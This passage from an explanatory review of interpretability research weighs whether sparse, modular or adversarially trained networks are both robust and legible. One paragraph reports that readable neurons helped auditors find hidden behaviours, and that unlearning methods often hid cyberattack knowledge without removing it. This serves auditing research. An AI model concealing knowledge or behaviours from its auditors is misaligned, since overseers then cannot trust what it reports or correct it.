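Another circuit shows that such an explanation can predict failures. The circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is above it. Among 40 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05, so the circuit should close a nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the full model fails this way on long lists. It also fails when a comment before the list contains an unmatched bracket.

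Dense models of similar skill also failed on long lists. Sparsity therefore made this vulnerability to misleading inputs much easier to find, but didn't create it. However, Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they examined by hand partly because the circuits looked simple, and each one took about a day's work. The bracket circuit's components also had hundreds of other connections, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

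### Whether the small circuits are real

Counting connections makes sparse models look more readable than they are, just as counting weights does for pruned models. In a dense network, 40 nodes that feed 40 others have 1,600 connections. A sparse network could have the same number of nodes but only 100 connections, and its circuit would be 16 times smaller by this measure.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes instead and still found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. But Drori found that the search can produce circuits that the model doesn't really use. In one test, the task was to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", which makes no sense in the sentences used. The search nevertheless found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate.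 A sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

Another test used a simplified version of the indirect-object task, in which the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and on such sentences the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right word a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they must have followed the wrong rule.

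Removing many nodes at once can make a wrong explanation look right, as with the lenient test that Bushnaq and colleagues rejected. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, not that sparse training fails, but an auditor should still treat the factor of 16 with caution until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter test.

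*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), another follow-up, examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the idea that sparse training makes models easier to read, with evidence other than circuit size.

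### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference arises because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights prevent. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls it a challenge to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

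The results fit the budget view fairly well. When Gao and colleagues made a model's weights sparser without changing its size, the model became easier to read but less capable. When they made the model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both easier to read and more capable. A larger model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron can have a narrower role.

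*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found something similar by limiting how many neurons in a layer can be active at once, instead of how many weights the model has. Most of the model's neurons had a single meaning, and a moderate increase in width could offset the loss in performance even when very few neurons were active.

Starting from an existing dense model may also reduce this disadvantage. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned to translate between their internal states. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed the dense model's prediction too. They call these results preliminary. Zhang also cites work by Yan and colleagues, who rewrote the weights of an existing language model as combinations of sparser pieces and found smaller circuits.

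### The missing test of damage tolerance

Sparse training is a better test of the trade-off than pruning, because it does seem to make models easier to read. The next step would be to test whether the readable models are also more fragile, but no published study appears to have measured how random damage affects weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues deleted the circuits they had found, which shows that those circuits matter, but not how the model responds to random faults throughout the network.

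Suppose all 12 nodes of the quotation-mark circuit are essential and have no backups. If a random 10% of the model's nodes fail, the whole circuit has a 0.9^12, or 28%, chance of surviving. If only 1% fail, the chance is 89%. A small circuit, like the 32-cell core on Thompson's chip, has fewer parts that can fail, but the failure of any one of them could disable it.

Ablation is more likely to hit a larger circuit, but such a circuit can lose some nodes without failing. The average circuit in Zhang's original vision model had about 11,000 nodes. The model kept 76% of its accuracy when a tenth of all its nodes were ablated, so most of the nodes in its circuits cannot have been individually essential.

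Sparse training doesn't remove all redundancy, either. In the bracket circuit, a second attention layer largely repeats a signal from an earlier one. Replacing the later signal with a scaled copy of the earlier one did about a sixth as much harm as setting it to zero. Gao and colleagues removed this repetition by hand to simplify their explanation.

A direct test would ablate growing random shares of the nodes in dense and sparse models that predict code equally well, and compare how soon they fail on the same 20 tasks. If the sparse models failed at much smaller shares, that would be the best evidence yet for the opacity view. A second test would use wider sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights. If the extra width closed the gap, the conflict would come from a shortage of parts, as the budget view predicts.

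### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Some researchers now dispute the assumption behind all of this work, that ordinary networks are hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary checks of a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how much weak activity one ignores and on what counts as one job.

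The essay also describes an experiment on InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. After some changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them largely readable. The smaller ones had neurons for more general concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. If this holds up, having fewer parts makes a network's concepts more general but not necessarily confusing, which counts against a simple form of the budget view.

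Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from another language model, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons could be used to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. When a simulation based on the description replaced an ablated neuron, it repaired only 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair.

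The 92.2% figure is more useful for judging how many parts a person must consider to explain a prediction. It doesn't measure robustness to random damage, because the experimenters removed only the weakest activations. The number of parts can still be very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Two measures of legibility can therefore move in opposite directions, since a larger model's neurons may be easier to name while each prediction takes more of them to explain.

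In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The model's knowledge was therefore fairly robust to the loss of single neurons and still partly readable, even without pruning.

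In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that readable neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. In models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

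## Do separate modules give both robustness and legibility?

Modules can limit damage and sometimes make a network easier to read, but they don't provide backups. An explanation that involves thousands of neurons is hard to follow, even if a person can name the role of each one. According to the clarity view, modules with separate jobs should make a network both easier to follow and more robust. But Simon's watchmaker Hora built his watches from modules, and a finished watch still had no spare parts. Experiments on networks have given a similar result.

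### A score for modularity

A widely used score for modularity, called Q, depends only on how the parts of a network connect. Divide the network into modules, and count two ends for every connection, one at each part it joins. Then

Q = sum over modules of [share of connections inside the module − (share of connection ends in the module)²]

The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the module if the ends paired up at random.

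Consider two triangles joined by one edge. The network has 7 edges and 14 ends. Each triangle has 3 edges inside it and 7 ends, so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36

Removing the joining edge would raise Q only to 0.5, the highest possible score for two modules. The maximum rises with the number of modules, so scores from very different networks are hard to compare. Researchers usually report Q for the best division they can find.

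A high Q means that the network divides neatly into modules, but not that each module has a nameable role. Q would be the same whatever functions the six corners of the triangles had.

### Why modules evolve

Simulated evolution towards a fixed goal usually produces non-modular networks. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that modules evolved when the goal kept switching between different combinations of the same subgoals. One of their tasks used an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. The goal switched between reporting whether both sides showed a certain kind of pattern and whether either side did. Networks evolved a module for each subgoal and adapted to each switch by rewiring the connections between modules. When the goal stayed fixed, even networks that started out modular soon gained connections that improved their performance but made them less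 modular.

It isn't clear how often this happens in nature. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) found that bacteria from more variable environments had more modular metabolic networks. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questions that link. In simulations, changing goals are not always enough to produce modularity. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites evolved against each other, but modularity did not increase under any settings. Changing goals are not always necessary either. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) argues that modules can also arise when one genome has to produce new patterns of gene activity while keeping the old ones.

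Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that modules can evolve under a fixed goal if connections are penalised, as they are in brains, where long connections take up energy and space. They evolved networks to detect whether both sides of the eight-pixel retina showed an object. In 50 runs, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible images that a network got right. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a lower total squared length of connections, but this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

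| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of images correct | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that answers for the left side and one for the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The connection cost therefore made the networks better at the task as well as more modular. Clune and colleagues accept that the best modular design may be worse than the best non-modular one. But evolution seldom finds the best design, and networks with fewer connections have fewer settings to get right. This result counts against a simple form of the budget view, because a shortage of connections made the layout clearer.

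The 39% figure directly measures one kind of legibility, since a node that gives the answer for the left side has a role we can name. In at least 17% of the runs with a connection cost, the inputs were in separate modules but no pair of nodes gave the answers for the two sides. So a network can have structural modules without its individual parts having simple roles. The connection cost also raised Q on the task of reporting whether any four pixels were on, which has no natural subtasks. Nobody tried to explain the networks with and without modules, so these measurements don't establish Clune and colleagues' claim that modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand.

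They didn't measure robustness to damage either. They argue that mutations do less harm in a modular network because each affects only one part, but their experiment measured how quickly networks adapted to a new goal. A network could adapt quickly and still fail when it loses a single node. The follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that connection costs also produce hierarchies of modules, and that hierarchy speeds up adaptation even after controlling for modularity, but it didn't measure robustness to damage.

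### Are ordinary trained networks modular?

Training doesn't usually penalise long connections, so there is less reason to expect modules in an ordinary neural network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) looked for them with a score called n-cut, which also accounts for connection strength. To calculate it, you find the share of each group's total connection weight that leads out of the group, then add up the shares. A lower score means a more modular network. In the example of two triangles, one of the seven ends in each triangle belongs to the joining edge, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29.

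They used an algorithm to divide each network into 12 groups. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads to other groups. They also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again, to check whether any modularity came from the arrangement of the weights or just from their sizes. The table gives average results for simple networks trained to read handwritten digits. "Grouped start" is a training method described below.

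| Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Average share of weight leaving a group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 98.4% |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% | 98.0% |
| Dropout, then pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 97.9% |
| Grouped start, then pruned | 5.75 | 9.20 | 48% | 98.3% |

Every network behind these averages was more modular than all 50 of its shuffled versions. But the modules are weak. Even with dropout and pruning, about 70% of a group's connection weight goes outside the group, while Simon's subsystems interact mostly within themselves. Pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14, but it also lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks by 0.98, so most of the improvement came from having fewer connections rather than from arranging them better.

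Dropout is more relevant to the trade-off, because it trains a network to tolerate damage. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, found that networks trained with dropout had consistently lower n-cuts, even though one might expect dropout to make networks less modular by encouraging each neuron to draw on many others. Training these networks to tolerate damage therefore made them more modular, as the clarity view would predict. However, the researchers didn't check whether the modular networks survived damage better or were easier to explain.

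The results were less consistent in convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns all over an image. After pruning, small convolutional networks were less modular than their shuffled versions, with or without dropout. A larger type was clearly more modular than its shuffled versions only after both dropout and pruning. Six well-known image classifiers trained by other researchers were each more modular than nearly all their shuffled versions, though sometimes only slightly. For example, ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.13, compared with 4.19 after shuffling.

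Filan and colleagues also tried two ways of making networks more modular. One adds a penalty during training that favours networks that are easy to divide. In tests on very small images, this didn't reduce accuracy before pruning. In pruned networks, it lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 but reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%. The other method, the grouped start, randomly assigns every hidden neuron to one of ten groups before training, then strengthens the connections within groups and weakens those between them. It barely reduced accuracy and produced the lowest n-cut in the table, but it had much less effect on convolutional networks. Even a low n-cut may reveal little about legibility, because this method chooses the groups before the network has learned anything and doesn't give any group a particular function.

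### Do modules match functions?

Another approach is to start from a function and look for the weights that perform it. This defines a module by its effects rather than its wiring, which is closer to how yeast researchers grouped genes by their interactions. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask to delete as many weights as possible while preserving one chosen function.

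In one test, networks had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The networks learned addition twice, with mostly separate weights, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and use it twice. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, deleting the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% but left the second at 100%. In a simpler network without such steps, deleting the weights for the first sum cut accuracy to 20% on that sum and 94% on the second.

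So the network had two modules that did the same job, but neither could back up the other, because each received different inputs and sent its answer to different outputs. The separation contained the damage very well, but it made more work for a reader, who would have to understand two versions of addition and might not notice that they are equivalent.

Csordás and colleagues found that networks often used separate weights for different functions, such as addition and multiplication, but rarely reused weights when a function came up again. They suggest that it is hard for a network to send different inputs to a shared module because the same weights have to direct the information and transform it. Even image classifiers had some weights that mattered for only one class. When the researchers removed the weights specific to aeroplanes, a classifier tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships,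 which also often appear against a blue background.

A module found this way has a known function by definition, and the researchers expected this to make the module easier to interpret. They didn't try to explain how the weights inside an adder compute a sum, though. Knowing what a module does helps an auditor, but it isn't enough to rule out an error on an untested input.

### Training networks that a person can read

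Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied the idea of connection costs to ordinary training. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ × sum over connections of (length × absolute weight)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A connection of length 3 and weight 0.5 adds 1.5λ, while one of length 1 with the same weight adds 0.5λ. The method also occasionally swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens the connections. Swapping changes the layout but not what the network computes.

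The resulting networks can be very clear. One network had to learn two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another learned to distinguish two crescent-shaped groups of points with only six useful hidden neurons, and the researchers could write the whole network as a short formula. But they mostly judged legibility by looking at diagrams of the connections, without a score or a test of whether other people could predict the networks' behaviour.

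Performance was often a little worse. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three other tasks. On three tasks that involved learning formulas, the error rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, but stayed small in absolute terms.

These networks also provide some direct evidence against robustness to damage. In the network with six useful neurons, deleting any one of the remaining weights could cause wrong classifications. Another network learned to add numbers modulo 59 and formed three parallel modules, two of which represented the numbers as points on a circle. Removing any one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters who correct one another's errors, but two reliable voters could still have given the right answer without the third, so these modules cooperated without serving as backups.

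The results show that a network can have modules that a person can see and partly explain, and still depend on every one of them. Modularity itself may not have made these networks fragile, though, because the penalty also removed most of their connections, and the researchers didn't put ordinary networks through the same ablations.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether modular training helps an algorithm find circuits in networks that classify handwritten digits. One task was to find the neurons that detect closed circles, by comparing digits such as 3 and 8. The circuit's outputs differed from the full network's by 8.9 on average after ordinary training, by 2.3 after training with a plain penalty on weights, and by 1.3 after modular training. For straight lines, the figures were 7.1, 1.4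 and 1.3, so the plain penalty did about as well as modular training. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sparsity rather than modules.

Finding a circuit in the modular network took only about 2% less time than in an ordinary one, and the swaps increased the memory needed for training by about half. The circuits may also have been less readable than their names suggest, since neurons that distinguish a 3 from an 8 may not be detecting circles. Nainani adds that squeezing a network into modules could increase superposition. In that case, the circuit would be smaller but harder to explain.

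### Containing damage and surviving it

A calculation shows why containing damage differs from surviving it. Suppose a system has 100 parts and performs ten functions, and each part has a 1% chance of failing. In a tangled design, every function needs all 100 parts, while in a modular design each function needs only its own ten. The system can also have spares, which take over perfectly when something fails.

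| Design | Parts | Average number of functions that survive | Chance that all ten survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled | 100 | 3.7 | 37% |
| Modular | 100 | 9.0 | 37% |
| Tangled, with a spare copy of the whole system | 200 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Modular, with a spare for each module | 200 | 9.9 | 91% |

Without spares, modules greatly increase the number of functions that survive, but they don't change the chance that all ten survive. They therefore help a system whose functions are useful separately, such as a house with a fuse for each room, but not one that needs every function, such as the network with three cooperating modules.

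However, modules make spares much more effective. In the tangled design, one fault in each copy disables the whole system, whereas the modular design fails only if both copies of the same module fail. The spares also add little to the description, since they are identical copies. As the budget view predicts, modules could therefore help a system be both robust and legible, but only if it has enough parts for the spares and something to switch between them.

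A system can also have its spare capacity inside each module. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with modules of 20, 40, 60 or 80 neurons. Each network had to remember a stream of ones and zeros and answer questions about the most recent digits, such as whether they contained an even number of ones. Once a network had learned to do this for one sequence length, it gained another copy of the module to handle the next. The connections inside each module stayed fixed, as in a "reservoir" (a fixed network with a trained output layer that reads its activity), while training adjusted the connections between modules.

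They then added random noise to the connections between modules, as a form of damage. Networks with larger modules stayed more accurate, which the researchers attribute to greater redundancy. But larger modules also need many more connections. The number of connections from one module to the next is the square of the module size, so modules of 80 neurons need 6,400 where modules of 20 need 400. Across the trained networks, those that handled longer sequences per trained parameter tended to be less robust.

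The advantage of larger modules is probably overstated, because the total noise was the same for every module size. By the usual measure of total noise, each connection between modules of 80 neurons received only a quarter as much noise as one between modules of 20. The study also didn't compare modular networks with non-modular ones or remove a whole module. Each module receives signals from the one before it, so losing one would probably disrupt all the later ones.

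Hamidi and colleagues trained a small second network to generate the connections between modules, instead of training every connection directly, much as a genome holds rules for wiring a brain. This needed far fewer trained parameters when modules were large, and it made networks with modules of fewer than 60 neurons more robust to the same noise. However, they did not adjust the noise for differences in the size of the weights, so this comparison is also imperfect.

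The generated connections were much more regular. Seven or fewer basic patterns could reproduce a set of 6,400 connections with 90% fidelity, whereas a random set would need about 40. The wiring was also very similar from one pair of modules to the next. This regularity should allow a shorter description of the network, but a short description can still be hard to understand. Hamidi and colleagues did not measure legibility and left how these networks work to future research.

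## Does training against adversarial inputs make a network more readable?

Adversarial training changes the examples a network learns from, whereas sparse and modular training restrict its connections. It has produced image classifiers whose features look much clearer to people, which is the main experimental support for the clarity view. But most of this evidence concerns which parts of an image matter to a network or what its features look like, not how the network's parts work together. The first controlled comparison of circuits in robust and ordinary language models appeared only in September 2026, and its results were mixed.

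### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Adversarial training assumes that an attacker will alter each input first. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write its goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, and E means the average over all examples. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner "max" finds the change to each image that gives the highest loss, and the outer "min" finds the weights that give the lowest average loss under those changes.

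In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each image in small steps that increase the loss, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Training then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. This takes longer than ordinary training because every update needs a new set of attacks.

On a very simple task, the result can be easy to read. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks (2017)* examined networks that had learned to read handwritten digits under attack. In their first layer, these networks used only 3 of 32 filters, and each of the three had only one nonzero weight. Such a filter just rescales the brightness x of each pixel and sets low values to zero:

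output = max(0, αx − β)

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change it by up to 0.3. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a black pixel gives an output of 0 even after the attacker raises it to 0.3. A person can therefore read the filter and see how it resists the attack. But the filter works because the digits are nearly black and white. In a photograph, it would discard information carried by the intermediate shades.

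### Clearer gradients and recognisable features

For larger networks, Tsipras and colleagues plotted gradients as images. A gradient shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the loss. Across handwritten digits, small colour pictures and photographs, the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. Researchers call the second kind perceptually aligned gradients.

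Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the trained networks with much larger changes than the networks had met in training, up to 50 times as large for the photographs. Images altered to fool an ordinary network still looked like noisy originals, while those altered to fool a robust network often looked like real examples of another class. They judged all of these results by eye and described the experiments as exploratory.

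Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, went on to study the layer just before the output. They call a network's activity in this layer its representation of an image, R(x). Starting from one photograph, x₁, they searched for a change δ that would make its representation match that of another photograph, x₂:

minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

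With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the first photograph, although the network represented it almost exactly like the second. With a robust ResNet-50, the result came to resemble the second photograph, even for kinds of object missing from the training data.

They also altered images to make a single unit in this layer as active as possible. In the robust network, the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, appeared whatever the starting image. In the ordinary network, the results were mostly meaningless to a person. This test comes close to measuring whether each part has one nameable role, but the researchers again judged the results mostly by eye and tested only one layer.

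Engstrom and colleagues measured how closely they could match another image's representation when they limited how much they changed the original image. A small change was enough for a close match in the ordinary network, but the robust network required a change far larger than any used in its training.

Tsipras and colleagues' explanation is that people don't notice very small changes to pixels, so a network that also has to ignore them must rely more on the features people use. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) fits this account, since it found that robust models respond to larger patterns and rely less on fine texture.

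The explanation depends on training against changes that don't matter, and these are easier to choose for photographs than for many other kinds of data. Changing one letter of a DNA sequence can disable a gene. In a table of medical results, a small change in one number may matter more than a large change in another. The right set of changes depends on the subject, as Tsipras and colleagues accept, so clearer gradients in photographs are weak evidence about genomics or tabular data.

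### The cost in accuracy

Robust networks often do worse on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues use a simple task to show that this can be unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. The many other features are weak, each just random noise with a slight lean towards the correct label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction. Each has the right sign only 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of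 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is e, then

accuracy under attack ≤ 0.95/(1 − 0.95) × e = 19e

A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the task itself.

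The fragile classifier follows a short, exact rule, "average the weak features," but none of its 10,000 features means much by itself. So whether robustness improves legibility here depends on whether one measures legibility by the length of the rule or by the meaning of its parts.

Real images contain useful weak patterns too. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made faint changes to images so that a network mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that wrong class. A new network trained on these images learned to classify ordinary images correctly. The faint changes must have carried real information about the classes, so ignoring them should reduce performance somewhat, as the budget view predicts.

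Tsipras and colleagues also found that accuracy on ordinary images fell as they trained against stronger attacks when they used the full training sets. With only a few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy, especially on handwritten digits.

### Training networks to have clear gradients

If legibility and robustness share a cause, training for clear gradients should also make a network robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and small colour pictures in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They made saliency maps from the gradients of an adversarially trained network. They then trained a second network on ordinary images, penalising it if its gradients were large or pointed in a different direction from these maps.

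The second network was more robust than both an ordinary network and networks trained only to have small gradients. But the maps came from a robust network, so they may have passed on its robustness for reasons unrelated to their clarity.

Noack and colleagues also trained networks on smoother maps, made by averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of each image. These maps are easier for people to interpret, and training on them improved robustness further, especially against large changes to the image. But averaging made the maps both clearer and smoother, so the experiment doesn't establish which helped. The method also isn't a practical defence, because it needs a robust network to start with.

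Smoothness could explain much of the connection. Noack and colleagues cite other methods that limit how quickly a network's output can change, and these also make gradients clearer. Consider the function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

In the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the sine ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, but the slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. The gradient at one point therefore mostly reflects the ripple rather than the overall trend, which has a slope of 1. Removing the ripple would make the gradient much easier to read while hardly changing the function. It could also improve robustness. If a network added up 10,000 pixels with such ripples, the ripples alone would let an attacker shift its output by up to 200, by moving each one from its lowest point to its highest.

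This objection is strong against evidence from gradients alone. It is weaker against Engstrom's experiments, because the ordinary network represented two very different images in nearly the same way. Smoothness may still have made the robust network's features easier to find, since the searches followed gradients too.

### How overlapping features help an attacker

Another possible common cause is superposition, in which a network stores features as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to store three features. It can represent them as three arrows of length 1 on a flat surface, each 120 degrees from the other two. The overlap between any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the network's reading of the first is

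reading = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the network sets negative values to zero, it recovers 1, 0 and 0 exactly. Superposition therefore works well when few features are present at once.

Now suppose that the network detects the first feature only if its reading is above 0.7, and that an attacker can change each strength by up to 0.2.

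| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Reading with overlap | Reading without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered input | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Overlap lets the attacker lower the reading twice as far and hide the feature. This advantage grows with the number of overlapping features. If 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, changing each by 0.01 in the right direction moves the reading by 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1. The same overlaps can make individual neurons hard to interpret, so reducing superposition might improve both robustness and legibility.

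### Does superposition cause the vulnerability?

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with a toy network that compressed a list of features and reconstructed it. As the network packed in more features per dimension, it became more vulnerable to attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability.

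They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, which also changed the test inputs. But they found the effect in the other direction too, since training the toy networks on adversarial inputs made them more robust and led them to pack in fewer features per dimension. Many were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

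Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used indirect evidence from ResNet18 image classifiers. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, as expected if fewer features overlapped. In an ordinary version, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351 in the last stage, but by only 10% to 40% in earlier stages.

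Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, provide better evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability. They trained small networks to say which of several groups of numbers had the largest sum. An attack counted only if it changed the network's answer without changing which group really had the largest sum. When the network had as many dimensions as groups, it kept the groups separate, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and followed the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match).

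Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes strongly predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. However, the strongest correlation came from classifiers that were only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for those with ten dimensions.

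*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop features that are easy to attack. Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, the network had dropped all 70 weak features and kept all 30 strong ones at each of the four sparsity levels tested. However, the design made this outcome likely, because the network could hardly have protected the weak features. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while the attacker could typically make a change of about 1.3, by a rough calculation from Elimadi's settings.

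The main contrary evidence comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate each feature's share, p, of a layer's total activity, then calculated an effective number of features:

F = exp(−sum of p × log p)

Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

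Adversarial training sometimes raised this measure, F, and sometimes lowered it. F rose to as much as twice its original value in networks that distinguished two classes, but fell by up to 60% in those that distinguished ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features, and the smallest lost them on every task. In a ResNet-18 trained on small colour images, F fell by up to half in early layers but rose up to fourfold in late ones.

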